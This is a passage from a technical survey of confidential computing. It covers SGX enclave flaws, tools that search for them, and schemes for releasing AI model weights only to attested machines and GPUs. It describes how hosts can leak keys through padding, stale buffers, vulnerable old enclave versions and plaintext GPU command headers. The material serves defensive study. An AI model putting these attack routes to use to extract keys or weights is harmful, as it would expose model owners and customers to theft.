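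Cui and colleagues examined 14 runtimes and judged 10 of them vulnerable. They built working attacks on nine and confirmed the tenth, Red Hat's Enarx, by reading its code. Their attack on Intel's SDK targeted an enclave running the OpenSSL encryption library, and their attack on Open Enclave targeted one running the file-transfer program cURL. Several of the vulnerable runtimes build on Intel's SDK, so the ten failures were not independent. Of the four runtimes that were not vulnerable, Fortanix's toolkit and Alibaba's Inclavare avoided the flaw because they could not handle exceptions inside the enclave at all. Graphene-SGX and Ratel do handle them, and avoided the flaw through more complicated designs.

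Attacks of this type have continued. The Estonian technology company Cybernetica (2025) maintains a report on SGX security, to which it added SmashEx in January 2023 and a later attack, SIGY, in February 2025. It lists SIGY as representative of attacks that use malicious signals, the messages an operating system uses to notify a program of an event.

### Stale data from the processor itself

Software was at fault in the leaks described so far, even where the hardware made mistakes easy. ÆPIC Leak, an attack published in 2022, instead exploited a defect in Intel's processors. *Pandora* (Alder, Daniel and colleagues, 2023) describes the cause. A processor briefly holds data in internal buffers as it moves the data around. Some addresses lead to a device's control registers instead of to memory. One such device is the interrupt controller, or APIC, which gave the attack its name. When a program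 read from these addresses at an unusual alignment, the processor could return leftover bytes from its buffers, including data that an enclave had recently used.

This resembles a padding leak in hardware, but writing the enclave code more carefully would not have fixed the processor. Intel had to issue new microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor, to clear the buffers each time an enclave exits.

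Enclave software had to change as well, because the microcode does not clear the buffers while the enclave is still running. The host controls what every address outside the enclave maps to, so it can supply a pointer that passes all the usual checks but leads to a device. The enclave may then read the stale data and return it as part of a result. Intel told developers to read memory outside the enclave in aligned pieces of no more than eight bytes. For writes, it told them to use aligned multiples of eight bytes or surround the write with instructions that clear the buffers.

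These rules are hard to follow everywhere. Alder and colleagues found no such protection in three of the runtimes they tested, and a gap in the start-up code of Intel's SDK. A shielding runtime needs regular updates even if its code has no mistakes, because each newly discovered processor defect can require new protections.

### How researchers look for these flaws

Manual review found the first 35 flaws, but few projects have the resources to repeat it for every release. Researchers have since built tools that automate the search, using three main methods.

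Taint tracking labels sensitive data and follows it through the program. *STELLA* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to enclave programs without running them. It treats everything in the enclave as secret unless the developer has marked it as public. It finds each place where the program writes to memory that the host might read, then works backwards to find what data gets there. It treats encrypted data as safe.

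STELLA found 78 leaks in 13 open-source projects. Some could be exploited without a sophisticated attack. BiORAM-SGX, a genome-analysis system, created an AES key inside its enclave and had the host save it to a file, unencrypted. Another project printed a session key and a user's phone number to the host's screen. TaLoS, a library for secure web connections, copied its private key to an address the host supplied.

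The total of 78 needs some care because 58 of the leaks involve null pointers and occur only if a request for memory fails. The program then receives the address zero. An ordinary program that writes there by mistake crashes, but in SGX the host can place memory that it can read at address zero, so the enclave may write a secret straight into it. These are real flaws, and they account for 25 of the 26 leaks in sgx-dnet, which runs machine learning inside an enclave.

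Chen and colleagues confirmed the reported leaks by hand but did not measure how often STELLA raises false alarms, which matters because the tool treats nearly everything as secret. They also admit that its search for null pointers is unreliable. The projects averaged 30 stars on GitHub, so many were probably small, and the results are weak evidence about widely used products. STELLA would probably miss a padding leak in a structure the developer had marked public, because the mark covers the whole variable. Chen and colleagues did not test padding, so this is an inference from how the tool works.

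Symbolic execution explores a program by using symbols in place of actual inputs. At each branch, the tool records the conditions an input must meet to take that path, and a solver checks whether any input can meet them. One pass can therefore cover many possible inputs. *TeeRex* (2020) applied this method to SGX enclaves and found that Intel's generated checks were not enough for structures that contain pointers. It examined the application's code but not the runtime beneath it.

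*Guardian* (Antonino, Wołoszyn and Roscoe, 2021) calls an enclave orderly if it moves through set phases and follows the rules of each. On entry, it may read memory outside the enclave but not write to it. It may do neither during the secure computation, both during an OCALL, and only write on exit. Guardian also checks that the runtime has cleaned the registers and flags at the right points.

Guardian found no violations in four important enclaves written by Intel. In several others, it found a gap that TeeRex had missed. If the host passed a null pointer as an input, Edger8r's code skipped the copying step and passed the null pointer to the application, which then read its input from memory the host could still change. The maintainers fixed the problem.

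Antonino and colleagues say that an orderly enclave is not necessarily secure. Guardian does not consider exceptions or calls that re-enter the enclave during an OCALL, so it could not have found SmashEx. Its automatic set-up needs debugging information that commercial programs usually leave out. Guardian would probably also accept both of Lee and Kim's padding examples, because the enclave copies the padded structure out during an OCALL or on exit, when the rules allow it to write outside. This follows from Antonino and colleagues' definition, but they did not test it.

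Alder and colleagues' tool, Pandora, examines the runtime as well as the application. It starts at the first instruction and analyzes the exact memory contents that the enclave's measurement covers. The researchers ran it on 11 runtimes with four detectors, which looked for uncleaned processor state, bad pointers, violations of the alignment rules that followed ÆPIC Leak, and hijacking of the program's control flow. Pandora found 200 new vulnerable code locations and reproduced 69 known ones, and the new findings led to seven CVE records. The totals of 200 and 69 count code locations, so they are not comparable with the 35 vulnerabilities of 2019.

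Three of the findings show why it helps to check the finished program:

- Microsoft had fixed the handling of one processor flag in Open Enclave after the 2019 study. In 2021, while repairing the SmashEx flaw, it accidentally undid that fix, and the old problem stayed in the product until Pandora found it.
- The source code of EnclaveOS, a Fortanix product, contained a check for overflowing addresses. The compiler had removed it, because the check relied on arithmetic that the C standard leaves undefined. A customer who read the source and reproduced the build would have seen a check that the running program did not contain.
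- Intel based one of its enclaves for Windows on a bare test example from the Linux kernel. That enclave holds a key for deciding which other enclaves may run, and Pandora found 17 critical pointer errors in it.

Pandora's main weakness is coverage. The number of possible paths through a program grows so fast that no tool can follow them all, and the researchers stopped each run after 12 hours or when it had used 256 gigabytes of memory. Pandora missed at least one known vulnerability, in the Occlum runtime. A clean result means only that it found nothing on the paths it explored. None of its four detectors looks for leftover data in outgoing structures, so it does not check for padding leaks.

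Fuzzing, the third method, runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs and watches for crashes. Enclaves are hard to fuzz because the hardware hides what happens inside them and because they take inputs made of structures that point to other structures. *SGXFuzz* (Cloosters, Willbold and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first problem by extracting the enclave's code and running it outside SGX. It addresses the second by working out the input's layout through trial and error. When the program fails because it used part of the input as an address, the tool puts a valid pointer there and runs the program again.

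SGXFuzz found 79 bugs in 14 of the 30 enclaves tested, and every crash it reported came from a real bug. TeeRex produced on average about 300 times as many reports for the same enclaves, too many for anyone to check. Of the 79 bugs, 59 were in software for fingerprint readers. A single null-pointer error in an enclave from Goodix was enough for an attacker to read any of the enclave's memory. Goodix and another manufacturer, Gingytech, said they did not intend to fix the bugs, even after seeing a working attack.

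A fuzzer can find bugs but can't prove that a program has none. SGXFuzz worked poorly on code that depends on checksums or on data left over from earlier calls. It found no bugs in an enclave running the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, but this is weak evidence that the enclave is safe, because it reached only 492 basic blocks (short runs of instructions). Cloosters and colleagues could not tell what share of any enclave's reachable code they had tested, because each enclave includes large amounts of library code that it never uses. This type of fuzzer would probably also miss a padding leak, because the enclave still returns the right answer and doesn't crash.

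Later tools have filled some of the gaps. *SymGX* (2023) uses symbolic execution to look for pointers that cross the boundary, which its developers say earlier tools neglected. *EnclaveFuzz* (2024) is a fuzzer designed to catch dangers specific to enclaves, such as null pointers and outside data that the host changes after the enclave has checked it. In *Principled Symbolic Validation of Enclaves on Low-End Microcontrollers* (2025), Goossens and Van Bulck adapted Pandora to the small processors used in embedded devices, where they say automated checking of enclaves remains largely unexplored.

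## How model weights are released to an attested machine

A developer can encrypt its model's weights, put them on a machine it does not control, and withhold the key until the machine proves what software it is running. Engineers call this key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it from the model owner's side in their 2025 design paper.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The owner first encrypts the model, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and another key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. A key management service (key service) holds the wrapping key and uses it on request without releasing it. The owner can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, which needs less protection than the TEE.

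A machine that is about to run the model obtains the data key as follows:

1. The program in the TEE copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. It generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays in the TEE, and the public key goes into the attestation, which the hardware signs.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the host relays these messages.
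4. The key service checks the attestation. If the owner has approved the program, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the public key from the attestation.
5. The program opens the reply with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The fresh public key prevents a man-in-the-middle attack by the host. The host could pass off a real TEE's attestation as its own, but it could not decrypt the reply, because only the TEE has the matching private key. This protection fails if an attacker can forge an attestation containing a different public key.

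Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, a thief needs permission to use the service rather than knowledge of a key. The owner can log every release and look for unexpected ones. For an especially risky model, the owner can also keep the service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. However, anyone who can edit the permissions can decrypt the weights without breaking any encryption.

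The encrypted file still needs some protection, because a thief could store it for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. A cipher can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, and an owner who reuses a key for several large models may exceed that limit. The plaintext copy left over from training may be an easier target than the encrypted file or the TEE. The paper suggests destroying that copy after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE so that no such copy exists.

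### Where to keep the key service

The key service can sit in three places, and each leaves something exposed:

| Location | Main advantage | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service, in the owner's account | Easy to set up, and some of these services can already check attestations | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can change the permissions |
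| A server that the owner runs | The cloud provider cannot change the permissions | Traffic crosses an outside network, and the owner must build the key storage and the attestation checks correctly |
| Inside the TEE, alongside the model | The key never leaves the TEE | The owner must still build the service, and the TEE may have nowhere to keep the key when it shuts down |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient choice, but it conflicts most with the purpose of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one policy to gain access to the key, and decrypts the weights. The TEE cannot prevent this theft because the attack does not involve it. The provider could also decrypt the weights itself, and the owner was using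 a TEE to avoid having to trust the provider.

An owner-run server seems the more natural choice for a model on a customer's premises, because the owner can refuse any release. But the owner then has to write the attestation checks, and a single mistake in them can defeat the other protections. If the server validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one and still receive the key.

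Keeping the key inside the TEE removes the outside connection but is awkward to build, because some TEEs that hold a whole virtual machine have no lasting storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. The owner can work around this by keeping one TEE running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory. That could make leaks at the boundary more dangerous, because the key could be exposed through a padding leak or similar flaw for much longer. A program that gets the data key from outside can wipe it as soon as it has decrypted the weights. This is an inference, since no published study compares the placements in this way.

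### What RAND's highest security levels require

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise SL4 and SL5 as meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber organisations and state-sponsored groups to the most capable states.

RAND asks for protection against physical attack, an audit of the code, and a key for the weights that the TEE itself generates and stores. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the last requirement effectively means putting the key service inside the TEE. If they are right, an owner who relies on a cloud provider's key service falls short of SL4 however good the TEE is.

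For SL5, RAND also recommends that the owner employ experts to search for flaws in everything that protects the weights, including the TEE's components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an owner at either level may want to keep the weights from its own staff, starting with the first stage of training. Key release alone cannot do this, because it starts with a finished model.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of confidential computing.

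### What the program inside must not do

The program inside the TEE is a loader that decrypts the weights and the customer's prompts, runs the model and returns the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the loader to do only what inference strictly needs with the weights, but the hardware cannot enforce this rule. The rule forbids, for instance, sending the weights out through the loader's connection to the host.

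The loader's image is normally sent unencrypted, so whoever runs the host can inspect its contents, and the owner cannot hide secrets in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic loader that works with many models and contains nothing specific to any of them. Auditing such a loader is also more worthwhile, because it rarely changes and does not need a new review for every model.

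Who needs to read the source code depends on whose secrets are at stake. If the model owner and the service provider share the code, the owner can check that it does not leak the weights and the provider can check that it does not leak its customers' data. Customers can check for themselves only if the code is public.

An audit of the source code gives little assurance if someone else then builds the program. A service provider that controlled the build could add code to copy out the weights, and a model owner that controlled it could add code to read prompts. A reproducible build prevents this, but only if every step is reproducible. The steps are usually compiling the code, assembling it with its libraries into a container image, and packaging that image for the TEE. Where this isn't possible, the parties can use tools that compare the finished program with its source, or rely on an outside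 organisation to vouch for it.

Reproducible builds cannot reveal a fault in tools that everyone shares, because parties who use the same compromised compiler will all produce the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that developers were downloading tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them.

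Auditors can miss flaws even when all the code is public. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026), who reviews such systems, gives an example involving Venice, a service that resells access to AI models. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had covered the code containing a flaw in its encryption, but none found the flaw. It put customers' conversations at risk, but there is no obvious reason why reviewers would be better at finding leaks of weights.

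A larger loader is harder to audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. But a real system may still contain a Linux kernel and a large machine-learning library such as PyTorch, and a flaw in either can expose the weights. The loader also has to pass the weights to the GPU, which adds another boundary to check.

### Old versions that can still obtain the key

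The host can keep a copy of every image it has run, including loader versions with flaws that have since been fixed. If the key service still approves a flawed version, an attacker can start it on genuine hardware, obtain the key with a valid attestation, and then use the known flaw to take over the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe the possible result as devastating.

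A security update requires both installing the new version and removing the old version's measurement from the approved list. The second step is easy to forget because everything keeps working without it. Once the measurement is removed, any machine that has not yet updated will be unable to load the model the next time it restarts, so a customer may press the model's owner to leave the old version on the list for a while.

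Enclave software needs frequent fixes, so these lists are likely to grow. For example, Microsoft fixed the processor-flag flaw in Open Enclave and later reintroduced it by accident, so an owner would have had to withdraw both the versions from before the fix and those from after the mistake. Withdrawal also comes too late if an attacker has already used the flaw to copy the data key. The owner can encrypt the weights again under a new key, but the stolen key will still open any old copy of the file.

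Debug mode creates a similar weakness. It lets developers inspect a program as it runs in the TEE, which is useful for testing but exposes the program's secrets. The key service therefore has to refuse to release keys to a TEE in debug mode, even if it is running the approved program.

### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

"Confidential inference" can mean protecting the customer's prompts and answers, the model owner's weights, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals with separate designs, and a system can meet one without the other.

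A service provider might decrypt prompts on its own servers before forwarding them to the TEE. The provider could then read every conversation, even if the weights stayed secret. To protect the prompts as well, the customer's software has to check the TEE's attestation and encrypt each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Conversely, a company might run its own model in a TEE to keep customers' prompts from its staff, even though those staff have the weights on another server.

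Protecting weights also means guarding against more parties than protecting prompts does. A customer protecting prompts checks the attestation to guard against whoever operates the service. An owner protecting weights has the key service check the attestation, and must guard against both the operator and the customer. Many recent announcements about private AI promise only to protect prompts, so they are weak evidence that the same system would protect weights.

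### Designs and products in 2026

NVIDIA now publishes a reference architecture that uses key release to run proprietary models on machines that customers control. NVIDIA presents it as an alternative to two existing arrangements. A developer can run the model on its own servers, which keeps the weights secret but requires customers to send it their data, or it can publish the weights, which lets customers keep their data on their own machines but makes the weights public.

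NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a page in the same documentation, assigns key release to a separate authority, which by default has no administrative control over the host. The weights become readable only inside the approved confidential virtual machine and its protected GPU session. The page lists threats the design does not cover, including vulnerable inference code, a compromised administrator at the key-release authority, side channels and physical attack. Vulnerable code and physical attack seem the most serious for a model owner, because the customer can probe the software for as long as it likes and may be able to open the machine.

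NVIDIA asks for less auditing than Pattern Labs and Anthropic do. It says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on matters such as signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for cases that need high assurance. The customer bears most of the extra risk, because the model owner supplies the software image and can inspect its own code. The danger to the weights is a mistake the owner missed, which outsiders are less likely to find and report when the code is secret.

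Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. It runs Cohere's models in a confidential virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere's *Security Model* says that the service is designed to keep prompts and responses from everyone involved in running it, including Cohere. It does not state the same goal for weights. Customers' software encrypts each request with a key that the TEE generated, which protects prompts from end to end.

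It can also be hard to establish which parts of the vault outsiders may inspect. In its documentation, Cohere describes its container images and reproducible build pipeline as open source, but says that some firmware and virtual-device components from the hardware vendor and cloud platform remain closed. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported at the launch that Cohere still planned to open the full serving stack. The documentation may be more recent than the article, or the two may refer to different parts of the software.

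OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open standard for controlling access to model weights. "WCM protects the model from the customer," the company's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, such as the approved measurements and whether the GPU must supply its own attestation. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The exchange that follows is very similar to the one in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design.

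The standard also lets the owner withdraw permission after release. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the TEE must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the program must stop serving the model and wipe its key. This limits how long an honest installation can continue without the owner's consent, but it works only if the program inside the TEE follows these rules. Siddique also warns that a change of state reported by software does not prove that the key has been erased from memory.

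OPAQUE supplies 91 tests with the standard, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover signatures on the manifest, decisions about releasing keys, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Pogorelec reports that all 91 pass, but that they test only the logic of the reference software. They use synthetic certificates instead of ones from real chips and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key.

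Siddique calls the tests a self-test, not a certification. In a demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation article, the software released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused it to one with a different measurement. This is useful evidence that the policy works as written. The only evidence about hardware comes from OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

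The tests also do not cover leaks through padding. "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function," Siddique writes, and recommends reviewing the application for any path that could carry weights or keys out. A loader that leaked part of its key through padding would still have an approved measurement and should receive the key. This is an inference from what the tests cover, since OPAQUE has not published a test of this case.

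The largest AI developers have begun to put their models on customers' premises too. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres for the first time, through the AWS AI Factories service. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the models on offer, with Claude Fable available only in some regions. OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same service, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

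Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". It also says that Nitro v7, its own security hardware, gives "Zero Operator Access" to the AI chips, meaning that AWS staff cannot reach the data on them. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*), Amazon cites Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed the arrangement. These statements suggest Anthropic made hardware protection a condition, but they do not explain how the weights are encrypted or who holds the key.

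In this arrangement, unlike NVIDIA's, the customer supplies the space and power while AWS installs and operates the machines. Anthropic can therefore rely partly on AWS to keep the customer away from the host, as well as on any attestation. The customer still controls the building, so physical attack remains a concern.

Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the subject. Miller uses the term for systems that keep prompts from the provider, so the test provides little evidence of how OpenAI protects its weights. Google's clearest role is as a supplier, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic list its Confidential Space, along with services from Amazon and Microsoft, among the cloud products that provide some of the guarantees a confidential inference system needs.

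## Where weights cross boundaries in confidential virtual machines and GPUs

After key release, the decrypted weights are in a confidential virtual machine's private memory. To reach the GPU, which is a separate device, they have to pass through memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights before they enter that memory, so the padding failure mostly does not apply to them. It could apply to the accompanying control messages, which are partly in plaintext. This is an inference, because no published study has tested this hardware for a padding leak.

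### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

Disks, network cards and GPUs normally read and write a computer's memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA). They cannot do this with a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* explains that such a machine therefore sends all this traffic through bounce buffers, areas of unencrypted memory that the host can reach.

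Asad and Grunseid traced the traffic on a server with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and found that Linux's bounce buffers carried only disk and network data, while NVIDIA's driver managed a different set for GPU transfers. *PipeLLM* (2024) points out that the encryption of a virtual machine's memory is also separate from the encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU. Software therefore has to encrypt the weights again, with a key that it shares with the GPU.

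| Crossing | Who copies | Layout | What the host can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to virtual machine | The host fills a Linux bounce buffer, and the virtual machine's kernel copies the data into private memory | Pieces of the encrypted weights file | Ciphertext, and the size and timing of each request |
| Decryption in the virtual machine | The loader | Long arrays of numbers | Nothing, because the memory is private |
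| Virtual machine to GPU | NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights into its own bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them | Chunks (about half a megabyte each in one measurement) | Ciphertext, and the amount and timing of the traffic |
| Commands to the GPU | NVIDIA's driver and a control processor on the GPU exchange them | Queues of messages, each with a header and a body | Headers and queue positions in plaintext, bodies as ciphertext |

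The transfer from virtual machine to GPU matters most for the weights, and it is hard to inspect. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and found that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles this transfer in unpublished code. They saw CUDA obtain suitable encryption keys but called their account of how it uses them "reasoned speculation".

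Later measurements make that account much more credible. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a virtual machine and counted 8.44 gibibytes going through the decryption function. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) disabled the processor's instructions for AES encryption, and the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. That drop is hard to explain unless software encrypts the data on the way. Neither experiment searched the bounce buffer for plaintext weights, which would be a more direct test.

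The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region of its own memory. Yin and Wang say a firewall rather than encryption guards this region, which supports Jain and colleagues' description of GPU memory over Asad and Grunseid's.

Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the window through which a host normally controls an H100. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reveal anything sensitive.

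### Three ways to attach an accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three designs for bringing an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) into a protected system. The main difference for the weights is where they exist in plaintext.

In the **single-TEE design**, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. The main processor passes along ciphertext it cannot read, so its programs do not need a TEE. This would be the safest design against padding leaks, because the host-facing software never handles the key or the plaintext weights.

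The **two-TEE design** decrypts the weights in a TEE on the main processor, re-encrypts them for the accelerator, and decrypts them again there. NVIDIA's confidential mode works this way. Gu and colleagues explain that it requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them. The virtual machine temporarily holds the plaintext weights, the key that decrypted them and the keys it shares with the GPU, while constantly exchanging messages with the host.

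The **bridged design** suits accelerators that lack confidential features, or systems that do not use them. It extends the main processor's TEE to include the accelerator. Either the hardware blocks all other software from reaching the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone who could watch that connection could read the weights directly, without needing a leak of leftover bytes. Yin and Wang measured about 55 gigabytes per second between a processor and a B300 GPU with confidential mode off. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would cross in about 18 seconds.

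### What stays visible to the host

Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between a virtual machine and an H100. When the two connect, they establish a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, 32 of which belong to the engines that copy bulk data. Wherever the researchers could inspect the transfer of sensitive contents, they found the contents encrypted, but much of the information about the transfers was unencrypted.

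The clearest case is the queue in shared memory through which NVIDIA's driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts the body of each command in private memory and copies it to the queue behind a plaintext header, which includes a sequence number, a checksum and the number of elements in the message. For longer messages, the host can infer the type of command with high accuracy from the number of elements. The host can also alter the markers that show which message comes next. Gu and colleagues say this might let the host repeat, reorder or drop commands, although it could not write a valid command of its own.

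Timing also leaks a little information. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers through the control processor and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. The host could therefore estimate a transfer's size from how long it took.

The host can also read the driver's instructions for erasing freed GPU memory. The driver signs them, so the host cannot change them, but nothing protects the signal that the erasing has finished. A false signal could make the driver treat memory as clean when it still holds old data. That memory would remain behind the GPU's firewall, so a false signal alone should not expose the data to the host.

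None of this exposes the weights directly. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that reconstructed AI models by watching the traffic to a GPU, but those studies predate confidential mode, which makes such attacks harder. Gu and colleagues do not report recovering a model from the sizes, timings and headers that remain visible. A host could still estimate a model's size by counting the encrypted bytes during loading.

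Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers as well. They tested the H100 with driver versions 550 and 570, so newer drivers may expose less.

### Whether padding could leak here

A padding leak happens only when unused bytes still hold an old secret and are copied to where an outsider can read them. Model weights are unlikely to leak this way because each layer's are stored as long arrays of equal-sized numbers, which need no padding between them. Even if leftover bytes did travel with a chunk, NVIDIA's software would encrypt them with the rest of the chunk, and the GPU would decrypt them into memory that the host cannot read.

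The plaintext headers are a more likely place for such a leak. Gu and colleagues studied what the header fields reveal, but did not report checking whether the driver had set every byte around them. If a header had a gap or an unused field, and the driver built it in memory that had recently held a key, the copy in the shared queue could include part of the key. A virtual machine's requests to its disk and network devices could have the same problem. Both possibilities are inferences. Reviewers could check the GPU headers in NVIDIA's published kernel driver source code, but they could not check CUDA the same way.

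Memory sharing can cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A virtual machine shares memory with the host in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, so sharing a small message also exposes any other data on the same page. Gunthorpe (2026), in *dma*, replies to Mostafa Saleh, a kernel developer who cited this risk in arguing that a protected virtual machine should never open arbitrary memory to the host and should instead use an area set aside for sharing. The host can then read only the data that software deliberately copies into that area.

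The encryption does not protect logs, because the application writes them. NVIDIA lists applications logging customer data among the risks that its reference architecture does not cover. A log of prompts is the obvious example, but an error message that included a raw structure would also include its padding.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on NVIDIA GPUs disables detailed profiling, which could expose protected memory, and precise event timers, which could help with side-channel attacks. They had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to collect some of their measurements.

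### The Linux bounce-buffer leak

Linux's own bounce buffers have leaked old data, but to a program inside the virtual machine and not to the host. NVD's *CVE-2022-0854* describes a flaw in the kernel's handling of direct memory access that affected local users. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0854 kernel* (2022) rates it as medium severity and lists it as fixed in Linux 5.17-rc8, a test release. A second record for the same patch, NVD's *CVE 2022 48853*, explains how it worked:

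1. A program asked for a transfer from a virtual disk and supplied a buffer filled with zeros.
2. The kernel assigned a bounce buffer that still held data from earlier traffic.
3. The command did not actually return any data, so the device left the bounce buffer as it was.
4. The kernel copied the bounce buffer back to the program, including the old data.

The cause resembles that of a padding leak, since the kernel copied a whole area of memory without checking that it had been filled. The leak could be much larger, because the test that revealed the flaw used a buffer of 524,288 bytes, while Lee and Kim's structure had seven bytes of padding.

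The host gained nothing from this, because it could already read the bounce buffer. The leak endangered other programs in the same virtual machine, because their disk or network data might turn up in the buffer. Confidential virtual machines were especially exposed because they depend on bounce buffers for their virtual devices. NVD lists AMD's SEV and a similar technology on s390 mainframes called Secure Execution.

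Most of the old data should be harmless on a machine that serves a model, because Linux's buffers carry disk and network traffic, which the virtual machine ought to encrypt before it leaves private memory. The leak would be more serious if the machine ran a customer's code next to the loader and some program had sent secrets unencrypted. The records do not discuss AI models, so this is an inference from how the buffers work.

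The fix copies the program's original buffer into the bounce buffer before the transfer starts. If the device then writes nothing, the program gets its own data back. The developers took several attempts to settle on this fix. *swiotlb*, a message to the kernel mailing list, says that version 4 of the patch went into Linux by mistake instead of version 7. Von Recklinghausen notes in *fix swiotlb information leak with DMA_FROM_DEVICE* that the developers then added a reworked version and reverted it. They later restored part of it.

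Even the reason for the fix is disputed. In *swiotlb*, Christopherson rewrote the code comment explaining the extra copy and called the claim that the copy can prevent a leak "bogus". The copy makes no difference if the device fills the entire buffer or the driver reads only what the device wrote. It also cannot help if the original buffer contains leftover data. The copy did fix the case the test found, because that program's buffer had started with zeros.

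A later Linux patch, *iommu/dma* (Kelley, 2024), clears padding that could expose kernel data to untrusted devices. Linux gives devices access to memory in blocks of a fixed size. When an untrusted device needs only part of a block, the kernel gives it a bounce buffer instead, with padding around the data to fill the block. The earlier code cleared the padding after the data but could not safely clear the padding before it, which might have belonged to another transfer. The patch, which entered Linux in version 6.10-rc1, clears both so that these devices do not see "random leftover kernel data".

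Kelley's patch protects against untrusted devices in general and was not written for confidential virtual machines. It probably matters less for them because their bounce buffers are already in host-readable memory, so the host has had a chance to see any old traffic left in them.

### Why a small leak threatens keys more than weights

As with padding in SGX, a small leak here would threaten the decryption key far more than the weights, especially for the largest models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated that the largest models in June 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte key. The greater risk to the key is an inference, because no published study has compared the two risks on this hardware.

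Weights are also hard to collect through repeated leaks, because the thief would need a different part of the model each time, and a padding leak keeps exposing the same positions in memory. The weights move from the virtual machine's working memory to the GPU early and normally stay there, so later leaks from the virtual machine are more likely to contain prompts, answers or keys, unless the loader has kept a copy of the weights.

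A thief does not need every byte of the key to expose the whole model. With 28 of its 32 bytes, there would be about 4.3 billion possibilities for the rest, which an ordinary computer could try. Having four fewer bytes would leave about 18 billion billion possibilities, which would take enormous resources to try.

Once the weights are loaded, the loader can wipe the key that decrypts the weights file. This is worthwhile, but it does not protect the keys that the virtual machine shares with the GPU, which the machine needs for as long as the two exchange data. A host could record the encrypted weights as they pass through the bounce buffer at startup. If one of the shared keys leaked hours later, the host might be able to decrypt its recording, unless the software had replaced that key in the meantime.

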